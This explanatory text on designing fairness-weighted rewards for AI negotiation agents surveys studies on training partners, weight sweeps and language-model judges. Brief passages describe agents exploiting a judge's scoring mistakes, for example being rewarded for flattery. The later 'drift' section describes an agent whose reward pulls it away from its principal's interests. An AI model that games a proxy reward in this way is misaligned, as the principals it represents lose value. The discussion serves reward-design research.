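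Multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis that scores options on several criteria, offers a more systematic method called swing weighting. The principal imagines a deal that is as bad as possible on every term and chooses the term they would most like to move from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points, and the principal rates the other swings against it. The buyer might answer:

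| Term | Swing from worst to best | Points | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Saving nothing → saving $40 | 100 | $40 |
| Fairness | One side gets everything → even split | 30 | $12 |
| Risk | Falling $10 short of a $10 target → meeting it | 20 | $8 |

In dollars, the reward is

*R* = saving + 12 × fairness − 0.8 × shortfall

If the next item left only $10 to save, the money swing would be worth $10 and the fairness swing would still be worth $12, so fairness should get 100 points and money 83. Parnell and Trainor (2009) warn that many analysts set weights by importance alone, although the weights should also depend on how much each criterion can vary. A principal who keeps money at 100 because "money matters most" unintentionally changes the trade-off. Even people who allow for this variation often adjust their weights too little.

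The designer should then test the formula on a choice the principal can picture. In the earlier example of a single final offer, the seller has a 50% chance of accepting $70 and a 90% chance of accepting $85. A deal at $70 scores 36, a deal at $85 scores 24, and no deal scores −8. Offering $70 therefore averages 14 and offering $85 averages 20.8, so the agent would offer $85. If the principal would rather offer $70, the designer needs to review the answers.

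With a single weight, every step towards an even split also counts the same. But someone might pay $10 to move the seller halfway to an even split and only $2 for the rest. The designer can check for this by asking about each half separately, and then make the fairness term nonlinear to match the answers.

### What to ask, and when to stop asking

The designer can ask the principal to put a number on a value, or just to say which of two contracts they prefer. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) considers both kinds of question for a mediator, who only needs to learn enough to find a nearly Pareto-efficient deal. Comparisons are easier to answer, but the designer has to choose them carefully. In the $60 example, asking whether the principal prefers a price of $70 or $76 reveals only whether a point of fairness is worth more or less than $20 to them. Every other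 pair of prices between $60 and $80 reveals the same thing, because each extra dollar adds the same amount of fairness. To learn more, the designer has to vary how much the principal gives up for each point of fairness, for example by asking about a delay that slightly inconveniences the principal but saves the seller a lot.

*Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (2018) studies agents that bargain using only a ranking of the outcomes, and notes that critics consider numerical utilities too hard for people to provide. However, an agent that knows only that $70 ranks above $85 and $85 above no deal can't determine whether to risk losing the $85 deal for a chance at $70.

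Danielson's *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* surveys methods that turn such limited information into weights. One long-standing rule averages all the weights that fit a ranking, which gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 for three terms. The principal should rank the swings rather than the names of the terms, to avoid reintroducing the range problem.

Every question also takes the principal's time and patience. Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, calculate when another question is worth asking. In their example, an agent is buying software for a user called Alice. The supplier has offered packages 1 and 2 and has a 50% chance of accepting package 3. The agent may accept or propose a package only once it knows what that package is worth to Alice. Ending without a deal is worth 0.2 to her, and each question lowers her payoff by 0.2.

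| Package | Possible value to Alice | Chance the supplier agrees | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

A package's index is the guaranteed value at which asking about that package would no longer be worthwhile. The agent starts with the highest index, so it asks about package 1 and accepts it if the answer is above 0.325. Otherwise it asks about package 3 and proposes it. Packages 1 and 2 have the same average value, but package 1's value is more uncertain, so asking about it is more likely to reveal an excellent deal. Baarslag and Gerding report that this rule beat the other questioning strategies they tested.

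The 2020 Automated Negotiation League set its entrants a similar problem. According to *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, each agent began with a partial ranking of the outcomes and could ask its user for more information during the talks, for a penalty. These agents can use the answer immediately because they calculate the value of each offer as they negotiate. An agent trained on one fixed set of weights can't do that unless its designer also trained it to respond to new weights.

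### Why weights on payoffs can miss the even deal

Some preferences don't correspond to any weights on the two sides' payoffs. Suppose the buyer and seller can choose only between three contracts:

| Contract | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Smaller gain | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the buyer | $30 | $5 | **17.5** | **22.5** | 5 | 150 |
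| Even | $16 | $16 | 16 | 16 | **16** | **256** |
| Favours the seller | $5 | $30 | **17.5** | 12.5 | 5 | 150 |

All three contracts are Pareto-efficient, but no weights select the even one. If the buyer's weight is *w* and the seller's is 1 − *w*, the contract that favours the buyer scores 30*w* + 5(1 − *w*), and the one that favours the seller scores 5*w* + 30(1 − *w*). These scores always sum to 35, so at least one is 17.5 or more, while the even contract always scores 16. The worst-off rule and the Nash product both select the even contract.

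*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mining company with the same difficulty. The company can mine a site with only one mineral, a site with only another, or a site with some of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it satisfies more clients, but if that site has too little of each mineral, no pair of prices will make it the most valuable.

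If the even contract gave each side $18, an agent maximizing a weighted sum could select it, but only with a buyer's weight between 0.48 and 0.52. At 0.53 the agent would switch to the contract that gives the seller $5. A designer who adjusts the weights by trial and error could easily miss the range that works.

A weighted sum can still select the $16 contract if one of its terms isn't simply a payoff. The gap between the two gains is $25 in both lopsided contracts and zero in the even one. If the reward is the buyer's gain minus *b* times the gap, the even contract wins when *b* is above 0.56. (The switch came at 0.5 when the two sides were only dividing a fixed sum.)

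### Scoring each deal or scoring the average

Suppose the buyer and seller will sign many of these contracts, and they alternate between the two lopsided ones. Each side then averages $17.50, which is better than $16. Whether this counts as fair depends on when the software applies the fairness rule:

| | Always the even contract | Alternating the lopsided contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain for each side | $16 | $17.50 |
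| Smaller gain in each deal, then averaged | **16** | 5 |
| Smaller of the two average gains | 16 | **17.50** |
| Nash product of each deal, then averaged | **256** | 150 |
| Nash product of the average gains | 256 | **306.25** |

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls these two approaches expected scalarised returns (score each outcome, then average) and scalarised expected returns (average the outcomes, then score). They lead to the same policy with linear weights but can lead to very different policies with other scoring rules. The paper compares a commuter whose flexible boss doesn't mind one late day as long as the commuter is usually on time with one who is fined for every late arrival and so has to plan for each day separately.

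Whether to score the average across deals depends on whether the buyer keeps the same supplier. If it deals with the same supplier every time, alternating leaves both sides better off. If it deals with a different supplier each time, one supplier gets $30 and another gets $5, and the supplier with $5 gains nothing from the other's $30. A firm in that position should score each deal separately.

Even a regular supplier might refuse to alternate if its bad contract comes first. Suppose the supplier values each contract at a fraction *γ* of the one before it. Alternating beats a steady $16 for the supplier only if 5 + 30*γ* is greater than 16 + 16*γ*, so *γ* must be above about 0.79. The supplier also has to trust that the buyer will come back.

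An agent that balances gains over time needs a record of past deals. Roijers and colleagues show that when the aim is to raise the smaller of two totals, the best action can depend on what each side has already received. Here, the $30 contract makes the totals equal if the supplier got $5 last time, but more unequal if the supplier got $30. The software would have to include these totals in the agent's input and calculate the reward over the whole series of contracts.

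### Limits and priorities

Sometimes the principal wants a strict limit rather than a trade-off. A firm might want the biggest saving possible, provided that each supplier gains at least $10. Roijers and colleagues treat such a limit as different in kind from a weighted term, because any policy that breaks it ranks below every policy that keeps it. Among the three contracts, this limit rules out the one that favours the buyer, so the agent chooses the even one.

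Here too, it matters whether a constraint applies to each deal or to the average. If suppliers only have to gain $10 on average, the agent can use the buyer-friendly contract in 80% of deals and the seller-friendly one in the other 20%. The buyer's average gain rises from $16 to $25, but four out of five suppliers gain only $5. Training methods for constraints often control averages, so guaranteeing every supplier a minimum gain requires checking each deal.

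A priority ordering ranks the objectives and uses a lower one only to break ties on the higher ones. If fairness comes first and price is the only issue, the agent will always choose the even split, so the money term will never matter. A designer can avoid this with a threshold, so that fairness comes first only until the seller gains $10. When some contract meets the threshold, this works like the hard limit. When none does, the agent must walk away under the hard limit, but under the priority ordering it chooses the contract that comes closest.

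Both methods can sacrifice a large gain over a few cents. They would rank a contract that gives the buyer $16 and the seller $10 above one that gives the buyer $60 and the seller $9.90. If the principal finds that absurd, they want a trade-off, perhaps with a penalty that grows steeply below $10.

### Leaving the choice until after training

Designers often choose weights, train an agent, look at what it does and then adjust the weights. Hayes and colleagues object that this explores only a few of the possible trade-offs and leaves the engineers to guess at the principal's preferences. The agent's choices also become hard to explain. If the software records only that one deal scored 0.04 more than another, nobody can tell whether the agent misjudged the price or the principal disagrees with the weight on fairness. Recording each term separately solves this last problem.

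The alternative is to train several policies with different trade-offs and let the principal choose. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs. The choice between offering $70 and offering $85 shows why:

| Policy | Deal rate | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer $70 | 50% | $15.00 | $5.00 |
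| Offer $85 | 90% | $13.50 | $22.50 |

A principal who refuses to "pay for fairness" in an interview might gladly give up $1.50 for these results.

The designer doesn't have to show policies that are worse on one measure and no better on any other. Hayes and colleagues also describe a mild fairness test, called Lorenz dominance, that can shorten the list further. It removes a result if another has at least as large a total gain and gives its worse-off party at least as much, with at least one of these amounts strictly larger. For example, it would remove a contract worth $32 to the buyer and $2 to the seller because of the $30 and $5 contract, even though the buyer earns less from the second. The test keeps both the $30 and $5 contract and the even one, so the principal still has to choose between those.

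A designer can also train one policy that takes the weights as input, much as Liu, Wu and colleagues did with the level of caution. This would suit a firm whose goodwill towards suppliers varies from month to month with how much it needs them. But if the inputs are only weights on the two payoffs, the reward still doesn't favour the even contract. The designer should include a weight on the gap between the payoffs, or let the principal select a different rule.

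Researchers disagree about whether a single number is enough to serve as the reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton wrote in 2021 that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this and defends methods that keep the objectives separate. For one negotiation with known preferences, Silver and colleagues are mostly right, since the software can apply any of the rules above to the final contract and use the result as the reward. Their critics have the stronger case when the principal cares about averages over many deals, or hasn't yet decided how much of one objective to give up for another.

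### A language model's verdict as the reward

Some principals know how they want an agent to negotiate but can't express it in a formula. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) instead used the language model GPT-3 to judge the agent's conduct. Their agent negotiated with a fixed partner over how to divide books, hats and balls. After each negotiation, GPT-3 classified the transcript by whether the agent had shown the desired style, and the software converted its yes or no into a reward of 1 or 0.

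GPT-3 didn't see a definition of the style. It saw three example negotiations, each with a yes or no and a short explanation. Kwon and colleagues kept precise definitions to themselves so that they could check the verdicts:

| Style | Hidden definition | Alice's points minus Bob's | Proportion of Alice's messages that were unique | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never repeats a proposal | 0.17 | 0.99 | 98% |
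| Push-over | Gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 0.82 | 100% |
| Competitive | Gets more points than Bob | 2.92 | 0.74 | 88% |
| Stubborn | Keeps repeating a proposal | 1.36 | 0.52 | 82% |

On average, 90% of GPT-3's verdicts were correct, compared with 50% for a small model trained on the same three examples. The small model would have needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3. Agents showed the right style 80% of the time when trained on GPT-3's verdicts, 84% when trained on the true definitions, and 33% when trained on the small model's verdicts. GPT-3 had no clear advantage in judging versatility, where the small model scored well by answering no almost every time. Those answers were nearly useless for training, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good reward.

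In a pilot study, ten people chose their own styles, including "polite" and "ambitious", and supplied three examples each. They rated agents trained on their examples at 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, and agents trained on the reversed examples at 1.56. This shows that the examples had an effect, but the sample was small, and an agent with the opposite style is a weak baseline.

Kwon and colleagues also tested whether a description alone was enough, using simple games with four possible outcomes. GPT-3 identified the outcomes that fitted a named principle in 61% of cases, compared with 19% when the prompt left the principle out. Agents trained on its answers were 100% accurate on total welfare and equality, but only 75% accurate on Pareto-efficiency and on maximising the worst-off player's reward. GPT-3's definition of the worst-off rule was also partly wrong. A designer who wants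 that rule should calculate it from the payoffs instead of asking a language-model judge.

Among more recent projects, Liu and colleagues calculate their rewards without a judge, as do Tabacof and Joglekar. *Learning to Negotiate* uses one because its agents argue over open-ended questions instead of prices, and the quality of their final answer can't be calculated from financial records.

If the principal also cares about money, the designer still has to weight the judge's verdict against it. GPT-3's yes or no didn't indicate how many dollars a polite negotiation was worth, so the designer would have to ask the principal. The judge's mistakes also change the effective weight. If it gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong, polite conduct earns a yes 90% of the time and rude conduct 10%, so a $5 bonus for politeness gives the agent only $4 of incentive. The designer can correct for random mistakes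 by raising the bonus to $6.25. A larger bonus won't help if the judge regularly mistakes flattery for politeness, because it will only produce more flattery.

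## How weights and training opponents change behaviour

How an agent negotiates depends on both its reward weights and its training partner. The agent learns from the partner's replies, so the same reward can produce very different negotiators. Most experiments that retrained agents with different rewards used small networks that predate today's language models. Their scores are a poor guide to what a modern agent would earn, but the experiments do show how rewards and partners interact.

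### Two rewards and three training partners

Chawla and colleagues varied both the reward and the partner. In their game, two players chat about how to divide some books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items and can score at most 10 points. If they don't reach a deal, both get 0.

The work started from a training method that was common at the time. A small network first learned to imitate 5,808 human conversations. One copy was then trained with reinforcement learning to earn more points while talking to another copy that stayed fixed. About 80% of the human conversations had ended in agreement, so the fixed copy agreed to almost anything. In one conversation it accepted a division worth 8 points to the agent and nothing to itself.

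The selfish reward was the agent's own points, and the fair reward was the Fehr-Schmidt formula with *a* and *b* at 0.75. The training partner was the imitator, a selfish agent or a fair agent, with the last two made by the usual method. Training conversations that reached 20 messages counted as no deal. About 100 people then negotiated with each of the six resulting agents, and each person took part only once.

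| Reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal | Agent's points per completed deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% | 6.96 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% | 6.88 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% | 6.54 |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% | 6.32 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% | 6.43 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% | 6.12 |

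The partner made a large difference to the selfish agents and almost none to the fair ones. The $100 buyer shows why. Suppose it can offer $62 or $80 for the item that costs the seller $60. A compliant seller accepts $62 in 90% of cases and always accepts $80. A tough seller accepts $62 in 20% of cases and $80 in 95%. The average rewards are:

| Training seller | Money only, offer $62 | Money only, offer $80 | Fair reward, offer $62 | Fair reward, offer $80 |
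|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | **34.2** | 20 | 9.9 | **20** |
| Tough | 7.6 | **19** | 2.2 | **19** |

The money-only agent learns to offer $62 to the compliant seller and $80 to the tough one, while the fair agent learns to offer both $80. If the designer trains the money-only agent on compliant sellers and deploys it among tough ones, it will earn an average of $7.60 per negotiation instead of the $19 it could have earned.

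Some of the conversations show this kind of failure. When one person wanted both books, the selfish agent trained with the imitator asked for the books and the balls, although the balls were worth nothing to it. The person left. The selfish agent trained with a selfish partner also first asked for too much in one conversation, including a book worth 10 points to the person. When the person resisted, the agent asked for the ball and two hats instead, which gave it 7 points and the person 10.

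### How strong is the case for the selfish agent?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner is the best of the six. This is hard to support from the agents' own points, which didn't differ significantly, and two of the fair agents scored slightly higher. With results this variable, they would have needed about 1,000 conversations per agent, ten times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one between 5.58 and 5.99 points.

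The case for the paper's preferred agent therefore rests on the two sides' combined points. That agent and its human partners averaged 12.09 together, compared with 10.28 for the selfish agent trained with the imitator. But the fair agent trained with a fair partner reached 11.91, and the difference of 0.18 is well within the margin of error. The experiment gives good evidence that a tougher training partner can undo much of the damage done by the usual training method, but it doesn't show that the resulting agent is better than a fair one.

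Among completed deals, selfish agents earned significantly more than fair ones, 6.79 points against 6.28, but this comparison leaves out the negotiations that the selfish agents lost by asking for too much. The preferred agent earned less per deal than the other two selfish agents but did better overall because it closed more deals.

These rankings depend on scoring a failed negotiation as 0. If the principal could get *d* points elsewhere, the selfish agent trained with the imitator would average 5.58 + 0.198*d*, and the fair agent trained with the same partner would average 5.99 + 0.052*d*. The selfish agent has the higher average once *d* is above about 2.8, assuming neither agent's behaviour changes.

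In nearly 30% of conversations, the person and the agent entered different divisions, usually because one of them had made a mistake. The researchers corrected the scores by working out by hand what the two had agreed. A firm that deployed such an agent would have to settle these disputes with its counterparts.

### Fair agents that settled too easily

The fair reward didn't always produce fair deals. In one conversation, a person proposed a division that gave them 8 points and the agent 4, and the agent accepted at once. The agent's reward for that deal was only 4 − 0.75 × 4 = 1. The person's share included two books that were worth nothing to them and 2 points each to the agent. If the agent had asked for and received the books, both sides would have had 8 points and the agent's reward would have been 8.

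The fair agent couldn't see the person's values, so it couldn't calculate its reward before accepting. It may also have had too little practice at refusing, because it trained with another fair agent. Conversations with fair agents averaged 4.4 to 4.9 messages, compared with 6.3 to 8.7 for selfish agents.

Chawla and colleagues ran 388 conversations between each pair of agents. The selfish agents trained with the imitator or a fair partner tended to exploit agents trained on the fair reward. When two of these selfish agents met, they often repeated their demands until they ran out of messages, and both scored very poorly. The selfish agent trained with a selfish partner consistently scored well, and so did its partners.

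People liked the fair agents more and were more satisfied with their own results after negotiating with them. Among the selfish agents, the one trained with a selfish partner got the best ratings. These ratings matter more to a firm that will negotiate with the same supplier again than to someone making a one-time sale, such as a used car.

### Rewarding only efficient contracts

In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) trained agents to negotiate which of six clauses to include in a contract. Every clause helped or harmed each side, and the two sides took turns proposing a full list. An agent's neural network decided only how many clauses to change in the other side's last proposal. A fixed rule then made the changes that helped the agent most.

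The selfish agents' reward was their own score, with a maximum of 1. The prosocial agents got their own score only if the contract was Pareto-efficient and gave both sides a positive score, and −0.5 otherwise. Both kinds of agent got −0.5 for no deal. Once a contract meets the two conditions, a "prosocial" agent gains nothing by leaving the other side more.

In the human test, 38 of the researchers' colleagues each negotiated three times with every agent:

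| Reward | Training partner | Agent's score | Person's score | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Prosocial agent | 0.61 | 0.39 | 72% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 0.58 | 0.44 | 74% |
| Prosocial | Selfish agent | 0.57 | 0.57 | 93% |
| Prosocial | Prosocial agent | 0.58 | 0.62 | 87% |

As in the books-and-hats game, the agents' own scores barely differed, but people did much better against the prosocial agents. The incentives may have exaggerated the contrast. Participants earned a reward each time they outscored the agent, so someone who was behind had little reason to accept a deal, even a good one.

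The training partner again affected how tough an agent became. When two prosocial agents from different training pairs met, the one trained with a selfish partner scored 0.68 and the one trained with a prosocial partner scored 0.51. Two selfish agents reached agreement 88% of the time if they had trained together but only 59% of the time if they came from different pairs, so some of an agent's apparent skill comes from familiarity with its partner.

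The condition also worked less well when both sides had it. Two prosocial agents trained together reached efficient contracts that benefited both sides in 82% of negotiations, compared with 87% for a selfish agent and its prosocial partner. Sunder and colleagues explain that prosocial agents sometimes proposed clauses that hurt their own side. In one contract between two prosocial agents, a clause that took a point from each side stayed in the final version. A selfish partner was more likely to remove such a clause.

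They also trained an agent that could switch between the four styles during a negotiation, using both sides' combined score as its reward. It learned to begin selfishly and become more generous. Against people, switching styles produced nearly even scores (0.57 for the agent and 0.56 for the people) but did not improve the agent's own score.

### Weights on unclaimed money and on the group's average

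In the Nash demand game, two players each claim part of a sum of money without consulting each other. If the claims fit within the sum, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* tested 60-round games over 10 Czech crowns a round, with this reward:

reward = (1 − *ω*) × own money − *ω* × |10 − total claims|

The weight *ω* applies to wasted money, and the formula doesn't include fairness. Claims of 9 and 1 waste nothing, just like claims of 5 and 5. At *ω* = 1, claims totalling 11 score −1, the same as claims totalling 9, even though claims totalling 11 leave both players with nothing.

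Even so, the weight could help both players. In one test, an agent using this reward faced an opponent that followed simple rules based on human behaviour. Of the 11 values of *ω* tested, 0.5 gave the agent's lowest total profit (84 crowns) and the lowest share of successful rounds (28%), while 1 gave the highest of both (218 crowns and 95%). A designer who tried only 0 and 0.5 would have seen profits fall and might have abandoned the idea.

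The effect of the weights depended on the opponent and on what the agent could learn. When the agent updated its model of the opponent during play, the success rate stayed between 62% and 75% at every weight. When both players used the reward without learning, every round succeeded as long as both weights were at least 0.5. The best weight for one pair of players can therefore be a poor one for another.

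*A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* puts a weight *β* on the average utility of all parties, including the agent, and 1 − *β* on the agent's own utility. With three parties, *β* = 0.5 makes the agent's own utility count four times as much as each of the others'. At *β* = 1 all three count equally, so the agent still considers its principal's interests even at the most "social" setting.

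This agent is a hand-built strategy, so its user can change *β* without retraining. In tests with 63 agents from earlier competitions, it beat nearly all of the leading designs when the social part of the goal had substantial weight. This result helps a principal who has already settled on a high *β*, but one who is still choosing needs to know how much of their own utility they would lose with each increase.

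### Changing the partner and keeping the reward

*Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021) also used the books-and-hats game, but its agents exchanged simple moves such as "propose" and "insist" instead of sentences. The agent's reward was always its own points, but the researchers changed its training partner as it learned. They regularly selected the negotiations in which the agent's moves were most unfamiliar to the partner, had an expert model finish them in the partner's place, and retrained the partner on the results. If the agent began repeating an unfair demand, the partner could learn to refuse it.

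Ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed partner gave the agent the largest lead in points, but also the lowest agreement rate and the fewest efficient deals. Mixing in more imitation of human conversations had the opposite effects. Training with the updated partner gave results between these extremes. The expert was a model trained on a larger set of human conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how well human experts would perform in that role.

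Kwon and colleagues then asked 101 people to negotiate with the agents and rate them. The agents trained with the updated partner or with extra imitation were among those rated most fair and most effective, and people were most willing to be represented by them. The imitation-heavy agent won fewer points than the one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, however, and in one conversation it accepted a deal that gave the person all 10 points. People rated the agents just after bargaining against them, so they may have given high ratings to agents that were easy to beat. A principal should check how many points an agent won for its own side before choosing it.

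The same researchers also tried to encourage efficient deals by adding a bonus of 1 to the reward for any Pareto-efficient agreement. They tested this once with the agent's points on a scale of 0 to 10 and once with the points rescaled to 0 to 1. The agreement rate rose, but a smaller share of the agreements were efficient. They attribute this to the all-or-nothing bonus giving the agent too little guidance. The additional agreements may also have been mostly inefficient.

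All these rewards take some account of the other side or of efficiency, but only one of them favours an even split of the $40 between the $100 buyer and the seller:

| Reward | Deal at $61 | Deal at $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Own gain, if the deal is efficient and both sides gain | **39** | 20 |
| Own gain, plus 1 for an efficient deal | **40** | 21 |
| Own gain and unclaimed money, *ω* = 0.5 | **19.5** | 10 |
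| Average of both sides' gains, *β* = 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Fehr-Schmidt, *b* = 0.75 | 10.5 | **20** |

A designer who wants even splits therefore can't rely on a reward just because its inventors call it prosocial or cooperative.

### What recent language models add

Piche and colleagues' coin-dividing experiment compared language models only with a weight of 0 or 1 on the other player's reward, but a designer will usually want a weight in between.

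*FairMarket-RL* (2025) describes a reward for buyers and sellers in a simulated market. After each episode, a language model scores the outcome from 0 to 1 for fairness to buyers and for fairness between sellers. Two adjustable weights set how much these scores add to the sellers' profit-based rewards. Varying the weights would test the language model's scoring, since a larger weight gives the agents more reason to exploit scoring mistakes.

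Training partners still affect how language models negotiate. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained became less extreme only after its low offers had driven many sellers away. One of the sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained improved only against an opponent related to its training partners.

A language model prompted to play the partner may be too compliant, like the imitator in the older experiments. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that GPT-4o agents could match people's overall gains but tended to make concessions and seek acceptance, while people were more concerned with fairness. An agent trained against such a partner might meet too few refusals. The designer can check for this before training by sending the partner increasingly greedy offers and seeing when it walks away.

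### Running a weight sweep

In a weight sweep, the designer trains a separate agent at each of several weights and compares their behaviour. For the Fehr-Schmidt weight *b*, the designer might try 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75. Everything else should stay the same, including the starting model, the scenarios, the training partners, the no-deal payoff, the units of each term, the learning rate and the number of training steps.

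The designer should also check that the agents have trained for long enough. If agents with a high fairness weight learn more slowly, stopping too early could make the weight look ineffective, much as a low learning rate made Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest model look untrainable. Training a few agents for longer will show whether their behaviour is still changing.

The sweep is worth repeating with at least two training partners, one that concedes easily and one that walks away from bad offers. In Chawla and colleagues' experiment, switching from the selfish to the fair reward cut failed negotiations from 19.8% to 5.2% when the partner was the imitator, but only from 9.7% to 5.2% when the partner was selfish. A sweep with only the imitator would have overstated how much the fairness term helped with a tougher partner.

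Each combination also needs several training runs. Training raised the score of Tabacof and Joglekar's largest model by 0.078 in total, but the score moved by as much as 0.056 between neighbouring checkpoints. A difference of that size between two weights could easily be chance. Three runs for each combination of six weights and two partners would mean 36 runs, so a designer may want to explore with a small model first and then repeat the important comparisons with the large one.

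All the agents should face the same test negotiations, including some with partners they didn't meet in training. The designer can then compare results scenario by scenario, so that no agent looks better just because it was matched with generous sellers.

The main plots should show the principal's average gain, the counterpart's average gain, the deal rate and the gain per completed deal, each against the weight, with a separate line for each training partner. Failed negotiations should count at their real value to the principal. The training reward is unsuitable because its formula changes with the weight. A deal at $65 earns a reward of 35 at *b* = 0 and 12.5 at *b* = 0.75, although the principal saves $35 in both cases.

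In Tabacof and Joglekar's study, untrained sellers named a contract term in their first message in at most 26% of negotiations. After training at the higher learning rate, the two largest models did so in 77% and nearly 100%. Final scores alone would not show this change in strategy, so opening offers are worth plotting separately.

A small change in weight can also cause a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose the $100 buyer can make one of three final offers. The seller accepts $65 in 55% of cases, $70 in 60% and $80 in 80%. The average rewards are:

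| Weight *b* | Offer $65 | Offer $70 | Offer $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **19.25** | 18 | 16 |
| 0.1 | **17.6** | 16.8 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 15.95 | 15.6 | **16** |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 14.4 | **16** |

The best offer jumps from $65 to $80 at a weight just below 0.2, and no weight makes $70 the best. Near the jump, the two offers earn almost equal rewards, so some training runs may settle on $65 and others on $80. Averaging these runs would give a price like $72.50, which none of the agents offers, so the designer should plot each run separately. If the points split into two groups, or neighbouring weights give very different offers, more runs at weights in between will show where the jump occurs.

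Some abrupt changes in behaviour don't show up in the deals agents reach. In the ultimatum game that Zhang and colleagues simulated, responders with a low fairness weight mostly demanded at least half the money. At middling weights they abruptly became willing to accept 30%, and at higher weights most went back to demanding half. This willingness rarely affected the result because proposers at the middling weights almost always offered half, but it would have cost the responders money against a greedier proposer. To catch such changes, the designer can give every agent the same list of offers, including bad ones that it seldom met in training, and record which it accepts.

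A switch near the chosen weight isn't always a problem. If *b* = 0.2 accurately describes the principal, offers of $65 and $80 are almost equally good for the principal, and the designer can choose the one that performs better against unfamiliar sellers. If 0.2 was only a guess, the designer should show the principal both results. The $65 policy gains the principal an average of $19.25 and the seller $2.75, while the $80 policy gains each of them $16.

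## How a trained agent can drift from its principal's interests

In the last example, offering $65 gains the buyer an average of $19.25, and offering $80 gains it $16. If the principal cares only about money but the agent's reward has a fairness weight of 0.3, the agent offers $80 and the principal loses $3.25 per negotiation. That loss is the agent's drift:

drift = *U*(best policy for the principal's preferences) − *U*(policy trained on the designed reward)

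*U* is the principal's average utility. Both terms use it, so a high training reward doesn't count in the agent's favour.

An agent can also fall short because it negotiates badly. Suppose the designer trains a second agent on money alone, with the same model, partners and number of steps. It averages $18.50, which is $0.75 less than the best policy, because it sometimes makes the wrong offer. The agent with the fairness weight averages $15.50, which is $3.75 less than the best policy. Of that shortfall, $0.75 would have occurred under the right reward too, so the other $3 is drift.

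More training usually reduces losses from poor learning, but it can increase losses from a reward that doesn't match the principal's interests. An agent that has barely learned its fairness reward may still offer $65 out of habit, and will settle on $80 only once it has learned the reward well. If the designed reward rose during training while the principal's utility fell, that suggests a problem with the reward, whereas if both fell, the training itself went wrong.

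### When a loss scores the same as walking away

The best-documented case comes from Bergemann and colleagues, whose reward is

*R* = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + share of surplus

Parsing and execution measure whether the agent's messages are well formed and its commands work. As with the $105 purchase described earlier, an otherwise flawless agent scores 1.5 whether it breaks its limit or walks away. If all eight runs of a scenario score 1.5, the scores give GRPO no differences to compare, and the agent learns nothing from those runs.

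Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each model first imitated example negotiations (supervised training) and then went through reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, playing buyer or seller at random. The researchers tested every stage against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models hadn't met in training. Each test had 400 scenarios in which a deal could benefit both sides and 400 in which no deal could. In the table, the first figure in each cell is against GPT-4.1 and the second against o3-mini:

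| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller's deal rate when a good deal was possible | 97.3% / 94.5% | 49.3% / 41.0% | 99.0% / 95.5% |
| 14B seller's share of the surplus per deal | 39.4% / 33.2% | 51–68%, depending on the price tier | 40.2% / 37.8% |
| 8B buyer's share of the surplus per deal | 22.4% / 11.2% | 40.8% / 36.1% | 20.4% / 11.6% |
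| 8B seller's loss-making deals when no good deal was possible | 4.00% / 4.00% | 0.50% / 0.25% | 4.00% / 6.50% |

Imitation learning made the models hold out for better terms, but reinforcement learning later undid most of this. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. An agent can earn a share of the surplus only by closing a deal, so training favours closing.

This explains the loss-making deals better than it explains the falling shares. When a good deal is possible and the principal has no alternative, closing is better than walking away. After imitation, the 14B seller closed only 49.3% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1. Even if it had kept 68% of the surplus in each deal, it would have averaged 34% per negotiation, compared with 38% before training and 40% after reinforcement learning. By that measure, its principal was better off with the agent that closed more deals.

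The 8B buyer got worse at capturing surplus after reinforcement learning. After imitation learning, it closed 69.8% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 and averaged 28% of the surplus across all of them. After reinforcement learning, it kept 20.4% of the surplus per deal, so its average would have fallen even if it had closed every negotiation. This also lowered the surplus part of its own reward. Either the training failed to increase the total reward, or the buyer gave up surplus to score better on the other terms.

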